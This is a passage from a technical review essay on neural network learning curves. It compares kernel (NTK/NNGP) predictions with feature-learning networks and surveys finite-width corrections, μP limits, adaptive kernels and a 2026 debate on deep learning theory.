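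The dependence on architecture helps reconcile these results with earlier ones. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) reports that networks do worse in the lazy regime, and argues that this regime can't explain the successes of deep learning. According to Geiger and colleagues, the evidence at the time came from a network with one hidden layer that learned to imitate another network, and from a convolutional network (VGG-11) trained on CIFAR-10. Neither result conflicts with the finding that fully connected networks do better on images in the lazy regime.

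### Why settling on a few neurons can hurt

Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for the fully connected case in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*. Suppose the inputs lie on a sphere and the target is constant. Each ReLU neuron without a bias outputs zero on half the sphere and a rising value on the other half, with a kink along the boundary. To produce a constant output, the network needs neurons spread evenly over all directions.

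Feature learning works against this. In a network with one hidden layer, weight decay acts as a penalty on the absolute sizes of the output weights, much like the LASSO penalty in the diagonal network. The fit to n examples with the smallest penalty then uses at most n distinct neurons. Even without weight decay, very small initial weights lead to a similarly sparse solution. However wide the network is, it ends up behaving like one with about n neurons.

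The kernel's prediction is also a sum of n terms, but smoother ones. The NTK averages over neurons pointing in every direction, so each term has a kink only at a training point and at the point opposite it, whereas a single neuron has a kink all the way around the sphere. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle and both kinds of kink are isolated points, so the two methods have the same exponent. In higher dimensions the network's kinks cover more of the sphere than the kernel's do.

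Petrini and colleagues calculated the exponents for random targets with no preferred direction. Let D = d − 1 be the dimension of the sphere's surface, and let ν measure the smoothness of the target. Then

NTK: β = min(2D + 2, 2ν)/D

feature learning: β = min(D + 3, 2ν)/D

The NTK result is the earlier formula min(b − 1, 2a) with a = 1 + 1/D and b = 1 + 2ν/D, so 2a = (2D + 2)/D. If only the output weights are trained, as in the NNGP's average prediction, 2a becomes (2D + 6)/D. The table gives the exponents for a very smooth target, where the learner's roughness limits them.

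| Input dimension d | Feature learning | NTK | NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 2.22 | 2.67 |

In ten dimensions, increasing the data tenfold reduces the error to 4.6% of its previous value with feature learning and to 0.6% with the NTK. The derivation relies partly on an educated guess about the form of the solution, but simulations supported it for a constant target in two, three and five dimensions, and for random targets of varying smoothness. The simulations in the feature-learning regime needed a small penalty on the weights, because gradient descent alone would have taken impossibly long to reach the sparsest solution.

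For rougher targets, both methods have β = 2ν/D, so feature learning doesn't worsen the exponent. The exponents differ only when the kernel's exponent is above 1 + 3/D, whereas Spigler and colleagues measured 0.4 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The sphere calculation therefore can't by itself explain why lazy training outperforms feature learning on images. It identifies a mechanism, but the evidence that this mechanism operates on images comes from separate experiments.

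Petrini and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and lazy training again did better. They suspected that the harm from feature learning involved small smooth deformations, which move parts of an image slightly without changing what it shows. A good classifier should barely respond to these, but a fully connected network may need a continuous range of neurons to achieve this. They deformed test images by moving each pixel about one position, measured the change in the network's output, and divided it by the change caused by random noise of the same size. This ratio was consistently lower for lazy training on all three datasets, so the lazy predictor was smoother along such deformations.

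The evidence is correlational. Earlier work had found that architectures with a lower ratio tend to be more accurate, but nobody changed the ratio while keeping everything else fixed. The same networks also benefited from feature learning, because they learned to ignore uninformative pixels near the edges, but on these datasets the harm apparently outweighed the benefit.

The explanation doesn't extend to modern convolutional networks. The best ones are often not stable to deformations at initialization and become more stable as they learn features. Petrini and colleagues say the reason is unknown. They also expect feature learning to do harm with smooth activation functions, but by raising the learning curve rather than changing its exponent.

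Convolutional networks can, however, learn features too strongly. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, trained a VGG and three ResNets on CIFAR images until they classified at least 99% of the training set correctly. Accuracy on new images was highest at an intermediate strength of feature learning. For one network on CIFAR-100, it rose from 53.6% at the default output scale to 59.8% at a sixteenth of that scale, then fell at still smaller scales. In a simplified two-layer model, they attribute the decline to neurons that align too closely with directions in the particular training sample before the loss starts to fall. In a test on synthetic dog pictures, the best setting helped more as the dimension of the data increased. The result of comparing a kernel with a trained network therefore depends on how strongly the network learns features, which few studies tune.

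### How much the features change and how much they help

Göring and colleagues make a more general argument, in work that also appeared as *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*. They separate the *strength* of feature learning, meaning how much the representation changes, from its *quality*, meaning how much the change reduces error. They measure quality by the *feature learning gap*:

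gap(n) = error of NTK regression on n examples − error of the network on n examples

The gap is positive when the network does better. The comparison between true and shuffled labels was then used to test whether existing definitions of feature learning measure its quality or only its strength. A definition that measures quality should clearly separate the two cases.

The artificial target was a staircase function with eight terms, on 30 binary inputs. The networks trained on it were fully connected, with four hidden layers. The networks for CIFAR-10 were convolutional and included a wide ResNet.

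| What the measure records | True labels compared with shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| How far the empirical NTK moves during training | No difference on CIFAR-10, and a difference on the staircase that vanished when the output was rescaled |
| How few eigenfunctions of the last hidden layer make up 95% of the network's output | No clear difference on either task |
| Whether each input feature has a dimension of its own within a layer | Some differences on the staircase, but strongly dependent on the output scale |

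With 20,000 training examples, two staircase networks of the same design had test losses of 0.0000002 with true labels and 6.4 with shuffled labels. A measure that can't reliably distinguish these two networks is a poor measure of useful features.

Göring and colleagues accept that changes in features can help, and they attribute the networks' huge advantage on staircase functions to better features. They claim that a large change can be useless, and that a network can generalize well with little change if its initial kernel is already good. The shuffled-label test supports the first claim well, but it doesn't show how the strength of feature learning relates to error among networks trained on true labels. For those networks, the results of Yeom and colleagues suggest a relationship that rises and then falls.

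The gap also depends on the training set size, n. Göring and colleagues define a critical size beyond which the network's error is less than about a tenth of the NTK's. It was around 1,000 examples for the artificial targets. In the μP scaling, it stopped depending on width once the network was wide enough, and it varied only weakly with depth and learning rate. Comparing the two only on training sets below the critical size would have given little indication of how much they differ on larger ones.

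### The case for learned features

People who think learned features drive generalization can accept nearly all of this. Their best argument is that the gap between the network's error and its NTK's error isolates the effect of features. The network and its NTK share an architecture and a training set, and differ mainly in whether the kernel can change. When the network does much better, the changed kernel is the natural explanation. Geiger and colleagues, Paccolat and colleagues, and Vyas and colleagues all found that regression with the after-kernel reproduces the network's error, which confirms this explanation.

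On this view, the failed measures ignore the direction of the change. Göring and colleagues' own results support this. Their second measure counts the eigenfunctions needed to reproduce the network's output, which may be wrong. When they instead counted those needed to reproduce the true target, the count followed the test error closely as n grew. So the features did matter for generalization, as became clear once the measure took the target into account. But computing this measure requires knowing the target, so it describes good generalization more than it predicts it.

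Other researchers are looking for measures without this problem. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) examines the geometry of a network's representations, especially how well training untangles the groups of points from different classes. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) derives error bounds that depend on how far the trained network's gradients can be compressed into a few dimensions. Unlike a bound based on the initial kernel, such a bound can reflect an improvement during training.

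Defenders of feature learning can also point out that the kernel's clearest successes involve fully connected networks on images, and practitioners rarely use those networks for images. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, argued early on that a finite network's flexibility helps when the model is mismatched to the data, because a fixed kernel cannot correct the mismatch. This seems right to me, but whether ignoring feature learning does harm then depends on how bad the mismatch is for each dataset.

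### When a fixed kernel is an adequate stand-in

The most important condition is that the target lies mostly in the initial kernel's strong modes, with no small set of hidden directions for the network to learn. Whether this holds depends on both the target and the kernel, so it can't be determined from the inputs alone. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, give an exactly solvable example. They take one gradient step in a deep linear network, then run kernel regression on the features of one of its layers. The step adds a term to the kernel in the direction of the labels, which multiplies the old predictions by a constant of at least 1. This undoes some of the ridge penalty's shrinkage but also amplifies noise.

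In this model, the inputs vary more in one direction than in the others. If that direction has no extra variance, or the target doesn't depend on it, the step can't beat a fixed kernel with the best ridge penalty. The step can beat that kernel if the extra variance is large and the target depends on that direction strongly enough relative to the noise. With five input dimensions per example and 11 times the usual variance in the special direction, the theory guarantees an advantage when the signal-to-noise ratio is between about 0.13 and 0.48.

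When the inputs vary equally in all directions, a fixed kernel is safe for linear targets but very inefficient for nonlinear functions of a few directions. Bhandarkar and Hanin study linear targets, for which a linear kernel already has the right functions and only their weighting can improve. Ghorbani and colleagues study the nonlinear case, where the target has to be distinguished from a vast number of similar functions, and find that networks gain most when the inputs vary equally.

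The kernel must also retain the parts of the architecture that matter. The infinite-width limit preserves the effect of pooling but loses the effect of weight sharing in networks without pooling. Small learning rates, no weight decay and a large output scale keep a network's behavior close to its kernel's. Averaging several networks removes the random variation that the kernel leaves out.

Finally, the training set has to stay below the size at which the network's error starts to fall faster than the kernel's. The exponents match only if the ratio of the two errors stays constant as n grows, so equal errors at one size, or even a lower error for the kernel, can't show that the training set is small enough. A practical check is to train the network and its kernel at two sizes at least a factor of ten apart and compare the error ratios, though this can only rule out a divergence within the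 range tested.

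## Can the Gaussian-process approach be repaired by letting the kernel adapt?

Letting the kernel adapt has only partly repaired the Gaussian-process approach so far. Theorists can now calculate kernels that adapt to the training labels, and on a small image task these kernels reproduce the learning curves of wide networks that learn features. But the calculation must be redone for every training set, and none of the theories below has predicted a data exponent β for natural data in advance. Less ambitious repairs correct the Gaussian process for finite width or replace it with a different infinite-width limit.

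### Corrections for finite width

In the standard scaling, the kernel stays fixed only at infinite width. A natural first repair is therefore to keep the width N large but finite and expand the error in powers of 1/N:

error(n, N) = error(n, ∞) + A(n)/N + B(n)/N² + …

Two effects contribute to the first correction. A finite network's kernel depends on its random starting weights, with a variance of order 1/N. Training also changes the kernel by an amount of order 1/N. Only the change during training is feature learning, so a correction can improve the predicted curve without accounting for feature learning.

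Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022), in *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, separated the two effects in deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them. They compared a network that learns all its layers with one that learns only its output weights and keeps random hidden layers. The inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in all d directions. For L hidden layers of width N and fewer examples than input dimensions, the first correction is

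L · (n/N) · [(1 − n/d)(1 − σ²) + ε²]

where ε² is the variance of the label noise and σ² is the typical size of the functions that random weights produce, relative to the target. The formula is the same for both networks. The benefit of training the hidden layers first appears at order (n/N)².

The table gives an example with one hidden layer, no label noise, σ² = 0.5, half as many examples as input dimensions, and ten neurons per example. Errors are averaged over networks drawn from the Bayesian distribution and divided by the target's mean square.

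| | Infinite width | With the first correction | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hidden layer | 0.750 | 0.775 | 0.781 |
| Learned hidden layer | 0.750 | 0.775 | 0.771 |

The difference is small here, but it grows as the network gets narrower. When N falls to n, the error becomes infinite with random hidden layers but stays finite with learned ones. The expansion therefore misses weak feature learning and fails once feature learning is strong, which is a drawback in a theory of learning curves because n/N grows along the curve.

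Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used the replica method, which is not rigorous, but simulations agreed well with it. Their networks can represent only linear functions, so the result doesn't prove that first corrections are equally uninformative for nonlinear networks. But it does show that a successful 1/N correction alone is not evidence of feature learning.

### When width starts to limit the learning curve

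*The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* examines the same problem in nonlinear networks. It reports experiments with ReLU networks trained on polynomials that depend on one direction of the input, using 20 training sets and 20 random initializations for each setting. The infinite-width NTK's error on these targets falls as n^(−2), where n is the number of training examples. In a lazy network of finite width N, the randomness of the kernel adds an error of order 1/N, which more data doesn't remove. The two errors are comparable when n is of order √N. Ignoring constants, a network with 1,000 neurons per layer departs from the infinite-width curve after about 30 examples.

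Stronger feature learning delayed this departure and lowered the error both before and after it. Over a middle range of n, networks that learned features had lower error than the infinite-width NTK. With enough data, every network did worse than the NTK, because variation between random initializations kept the networks' error from falling further. A fixed-kernel prediction can therefore overestimate a network's error in the middle range and underestimate it when n is large.

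By the same argument, the departure for a kernel with exponent β occurs at n of order N^(1/β), which is ten billion examples when β = 0.3 and N = 1,000. This estimate leaves out constants, so it does not rule out an effect of random variation in the kernel on photographs at much smaller n. On the dog–horse task, the empirical NTK of a 64-channel network was already clearly worse than the infinite-width NTK with at most 64,000 images.

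The researchers also measured how much of the after-kernel's total strength lay along the target. This alignment increased with both the number of examples and the strength of feature learning. To see whether alignment explains the learning curves, they raised the eigenvalue of the target's mode in a noisy fixed kernel. Raising it by the same amount at every n lowered the error but didn't reproduce the different slopes of lazy and feature-learning networks. An increase proportional to √n matched them better. They took this rate from Paccolat and colleagues' work on compression, so the model explains the shape of the curves but doesn't predict how fast the kernel will adapt.

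### An infinite-width limit in which features move

A different repair keeps the infinite width but changes the scaling. In *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) derive the necessary change by multiplying the output of an NTK-scaled network by a constant α.

1. The tangent kernel is a product of two gradients of the output, so it is proportional to α². For the output to change by an amount of order 1 in each step, the learning rate must be proportional to 1/α².
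2. The gradient with respect to each hidden value is of order α/√N. Multiplying by the learning rate gives a change of order 1/(α√N) in the hidden value.
3. At α = 1, this change disappears as N grows. At α = 1/√N, it is of order 1 at every width.

| | NTK scaling | Feature-learning scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on the sum over N neurons | 1/√N | 1/N |
| Learning rate | order 1 | order N |
| Output before training | order 1 | order 1/√N |
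| Change in each hidden value per step | order 1/√N | order 1 |
| Change in the output per step | order 1 | order 1 |

For one hidden layer, this is called *mean-field* scaling, a term from physics, because each neuron responds only to the average effect of all the others. The μP scaling extends it to deeper networks. At infinite width, the output before training goes to zero, so unlike with the NNGP, there is no random function to condition on the labels. Instead, one has to follow how the whole population of neurons changes during training.

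In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, an early version of *Tensor Programs IV*, Yang and Hu (2020) considered every scaling in which the initial weights, the factors that multiply them and the learning rate are powers of N. Some of these scalings make training blow up, and others leave the output unchanged. Yang and Hu proved that each of the rest leads either to feature learning or to gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never to both. Therefore, no infinite-width limit in this family is a kernel method with a small correction for changing features. The theorem assumes that training time doesn't grow with width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) works out both kinds of limit for adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

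Yang and Hu also tested the feature-learning limit on Omniglot, where a system must recognize handwritten characters after seeing only a few examples. On both Omniglot and word2vec, the limit did better than the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks' results approached it as they got wider. In *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show theoretically that deep networks in this limit can learn features and still reach a global minimum of the training loss. This addresses the worry that training might get stuck once features can move, but the result doesn't cover the error on new examples.

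### Do real networks behave like the feature-learning limit?

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained μP networks of many widths to find where extra width stops making a difference.

| Dataset | Network | Training | Width beyond which curves nearly agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | ResNet | One pass | 128 |
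| ImageNet | ResNet | Four passes, with altered copies of the images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103 | Transformer | One pass | About 4,000 |

Practitioners use networks of all these widths. Besides having similar average losses, wide networks gave similar outputs on individual test examples and had similar internal representations. Networks in the NTK scaling didn't agree in this way. In an experiment that Atanasov and colleagues describe, widening a convolutional network from 64 channels worsened its test loss on CIFAR-10 in the NTK scaling but improved it in μP.

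On ImageNet and text, narrow networks fell behind wide ones as training went on. A single wide network did better than the averaged outputs of many narrow networks. Narrow networks therefore have a systematic disadvantage as well as random variation between starts, and in these experiments the systematic part was much larger. A theory that corrected only for the random variation would miss most of the gap.

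These results make μP a better starting point than the NTK for a theory of real networks, but they don't yet provide a theory of learning curves. Most of the measurements come from training on fresh examples, so they show how loss falls during a run, not how the final error depends on the size of a fixed training set. When Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues trained repeatedly on 200,000 images, the test losses of networks of different widths still converged, but the training losses didn't. The researchers also approximated the infinite-width limit with the widest network they could train, rather than calculating it.

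### A kernel that solves its own equation

One could predict the error of a feature-learning network by calculating the kernel it will have after training and using that kernel in the ordinary regression formula. This calculation is circular because the kernel determines which errors remain on the training set, those errors determine how the features change, and the features determine the kernel. In an adaptive-kernel theory, one solves for a kernel that is consistent with all three dependencies.

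Since rescaling the whole kernel doesn't change zero-ridge predictions, adaptation can improve them only by strengthening some directions relative to others. According to *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025), in several theories where width grows in proportion to the number of examples, the average prediction stays the same as in the lazy limit and only its variance changes. Lauditi and colleagues instead keep the number of examples fixed, take the width to infinity in μP, and find that the predictions do change.

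Their simplest case is a Bayesian deep linear network with whitened inputs, which means that each training input is initially similar only to itself. The table of similarities is then the identity matrix. As the network learns, the table changes only in the direction of the labels. Let c be the kernel's strength in that direction, which is 1 before training. If the list of labels has length 1, then for L hidden layers

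c = (1 + γ₀²c/(δ + c)²)^L

where δ is the ridge and γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. With one hidden layer and no ridge, this reduces to

c = 1 + γ₀²/c

When γ₀² = 2, the only positive solution is c = 2. If c stayed at 1, the right-hand side would be 3, so the kernel would have to grow. If c were 3, the right-hand side would be only 1.67, because a stronger kernel fits the labels with smaller output weights, so the features change less. With two hidden layers the solution is about 2.9, and with eight it is about 7.2.

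Suppose there are two training inputs with opposite labels. At c = 2, the table of similarities changes as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Each input with itself | 1 | 1.5 |
| The two inputs with each other | 0 | −0.5 |

If the labels were equal, the similarity between the inputs would be +0.5 instead. So the labels have changed which inputs are similar under the kernel, which can't happen in a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel.

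This change alone doesn't improve predictions on new inputs if the ridge is zero. In a linear network, a new input's similarities to the training inputs change in the label direction by the same factor as the training inputs' similarities to each other, so the factor cancels in the regression formula. With a ridge of 0.5, increasing c from 1 to 2 raises every prediction by 20%, because the network recovers 80% of the labels instead of 67%. Similarly, in Bhandarkar and Hanin's model, one training step multiplies the old predictions by a constant. A larger benefit requires nonlinear neurons, which can build more complicated functions from a strengthened direction.

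### Predicted learning curves for nonlinear networks

For nonlinear networks, Lauditi and colleagues derived two kernels, one for Bayesian networks and one for networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay. Both must be solved numerically, because the hidden values no longer follow a Gaussian distribution once the network learns features.

The predictions were tested on networks with one hidden layer of 5,000 neurons that learned to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. The predicted test losses closely followed those of the trained networks as the training set grew. The adaptive kernels had lower losses than the fixed ones on larger training sets, but on some small ones the fixed kernel did better because the adaptive kernels overfitted. The predictions for a small convolutional network with a width of about 1,000 were similarly accurate.

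This is the most direct success among the repairs, since the calculated curves describe networks whose features change. Its scope is narrow, with two classes, shallow networks and no reported exponents. The theory for gradient descent also depends on weight decay, which gradually removes the influence of the random starting weights. In one test without weight decay, the trained network did not match regression with its final kernel. In several earlier experiments, the final kernel reproduced the network's error well, and theorists don't yet fully understand when it should.

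A test on a five-layer network trained on 1,000 images provides weaker evidence. Lauditi and colleagues started the numerical solution from the trained network's kernels with some noise added, and the solution returned to those kernels. The trained kernels therefore solve the equations, but the calculation didn't find them independently.

### Estimating sample needs without solving the equations

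Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, avoid the numerical work by estimating only how the required number of examples scales with problem size. They start from the probability that a network with random weights produces a function close to the target. The rarer such networks are, the more examples it takes to single them out. The bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis is based on the same idea. If the probability is e^(−E), learning takes at least about E examples, up to a factor that depends on the ridge.

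Calculating E exactly is usually too hard, so Rubin and colleagues compare a few patterns of learning that could lead a network to represent the target. A layer can stay lazy, strengthen its kernel along one feature, or have some of its neurons specialize in one feature. Strengthening the kernel along a feature strengthens the mth power of that feature much more, so a tenfold increase for a direction becomes a thousandfold increase for its cube. The pattern with the lowest E shows how the network will probably learn and how many examples it needs.

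Suppose a network with two hidden layers, of widths N₁ and N₂, learns the cubic Hermite polynomial of one direction in d dimensions, and M neurons in the second layer specialize in that direction. Each specialized neuron adds about d to E, because random weights rarely align with one given direction out of d. The output weights add about N₂/M, because fewer specialized neurons need larger output weights. The total, Md + N₂/M, is smallest at M = √(N₂/d), where it is of order √(N₂d). The table leaves out constants and uses d = 100, N₁ = 100 and N₂ = 10,000.

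| Pattern | Order of examples | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers lazy | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| First layer lazy, some second-layer neurons specialize in the direction | √(N₂d) | 1,000 |
| Some first-layer neurons specialize in the direction, and the second layer represents the cubic | (N₁N₂d)^(1/3) | 460 |

When both widths are proportional to d, the two patterns with feature learning need about d examples, compared with d³ for the kernel. This agrees with the earlier theory of single-index targets, but the derivation takes only a few lines of algebra. The lazy pattern needs the fewest examples of the three only if N₂ exceeds d⁵ and N₁N₂ exceeds d⁸, which would require extremely wide layers.

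The experiments supported these estimates. When Rubin and colleagues plotted the curves against n/d, those for different input dimensions nearly coincided. Widening the first layer moved the specialized neurons from the first layer to the second, as the theory predicts. For a simple attention layer with H heads and a context of L tokens, they predicted that learning a cubic target takes about √(HLd³) examples, instead of the Ld³ required in the lazy pattern. The measured dependence on L and d agreed. With one head, 100 tokens and d = 16, the predicted number is about 640 examples instead of 410,000.

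These estimates concern the threshold for learning one feature, not the slope of a learning curve. Deriving a power law would require the thresholds of many features and each feature's share of the target, and Rubin and colleagues leave interactions between features to future work. Their method describes Bayesian networks that have finished training, so it may miss features that ordinary training finds early. The lower limit on the number of examples can become uninformative when the ridge is close to zero.

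### What the calculations cost

For a fixed kernel, one diagonalization gives the eigenvalues and target coefficients, and a simple equation then gives the error at every n. None of the repairs is as convenient for natural data.

| Repair | Main computation | Result for the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| First 1/N correction | A short formula in the linear model | A change in error that doesn't isolate feature learning |
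| μP limit | Similarities for all pairs of examples and all pairs of training times | Error of an infinitely wide network for one training set |
| Adaptive Bayesian kernel | Repeated optimization and random sampling, with an n × n table for each layer | Error of an infinitely wide network for one training set |
| Scaling arguments | Algebra by hand | Order of the number of examples needed for one feature |

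The computation required for the μP calculation grows quickly with the number of examples and time steps. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 time steps, a full table for one layer has 10,000² × 1,000², or 100 trillion, entries. Training one wide network takes far less computation, but it measures the learning curve instead of predicting it. Lauditi and colleagues list the computational demands of their numerical methods as a problem for future work.

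An adaptive kernel has to be solved again for each n, using that training set's labels. Finding β therefore means repeating the calculation at several sizes and fitting a line, just as with trained networks, and faster computers wouldn't change that. Predicting β directly would require a formula for how the adapted kernel changes, on average, as the training set grows. The solvable two-layer linear model of Bordelon and colleagues provides one, but its features can only recombine the initial ones, and its β is the same as the fixed kernel's.

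### The 2026 debate about deep learning theory

In 2026, researchers publicly debated how far this kind of theory can go. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory resembling a branch of physics is emerging, and propose to call it "learning mechanics". It would predict average quantities such as test error without following every weight. Their evidence includes solvable models, infinite-width limits and simple empirical laws such as power-law learning curves. They count predicting the test error of linearized networks among the successes.

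They also accept that linearized networks often lead to overestimates of how much data a network needs, and that the NTK limit is probably the wrong one to study. Solvable nonlinear models each describe one part of learning, but "no unified framework has emerged". They list predicting scaling laws among ten open directions. They do mention one modern use for the linear approximation, since recent evidence suggests that language models stay close to it during fine-tuning.

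*Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response on the forum LessWrong, found the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. The reviewer thought that most of the research explains results experimenters already knew, and that few theories have predicted new ones. The main exception was the use of μP to choose training settings, such as the learning rate, on a small network and transfer them to a larger one. But the reviewer noted that one could also find the rules for doing this by experiment or from a simple model.

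One commenter instead suggested that if sophisticated theories of the learning process explain so little about large language models, the missing complexity may lie in the data. The reviewer replied that generalization also depends on the inductive biases of the network and its training method, and doubted that a theory of data would necessarily do better.

A few days later, the reviewer partly reversed this judgment in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had based the earlier impression of infinite-width theory mainly on the NNGP and the NTK, and still considers them a poor description of how networks learn. Further reading showed that the mean-field and μP work belonged to a longer line of research that had progressed steadily and made predictions that held in practice. The reviewer remained unconvinced that theory will explain why trained networks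 generalize, why particular architectures work, or which features networks learn.

I think this revised view is fair, but it gives little support to predictions of learning curves. The confirmed predictions of μP concern which training settings work as a network gets wider, and a theory can get those right without correctly predicting how the network's error falls as the training set grows. The reviewer's complaint about explaining known results also applies to most of the adaptive-kernel work, whose tests so far compare calculated errors with those of networks that researchers could easily train. A prediction of β for a new dataset, made before anyone trained a network on it, would be much stronger evidence.
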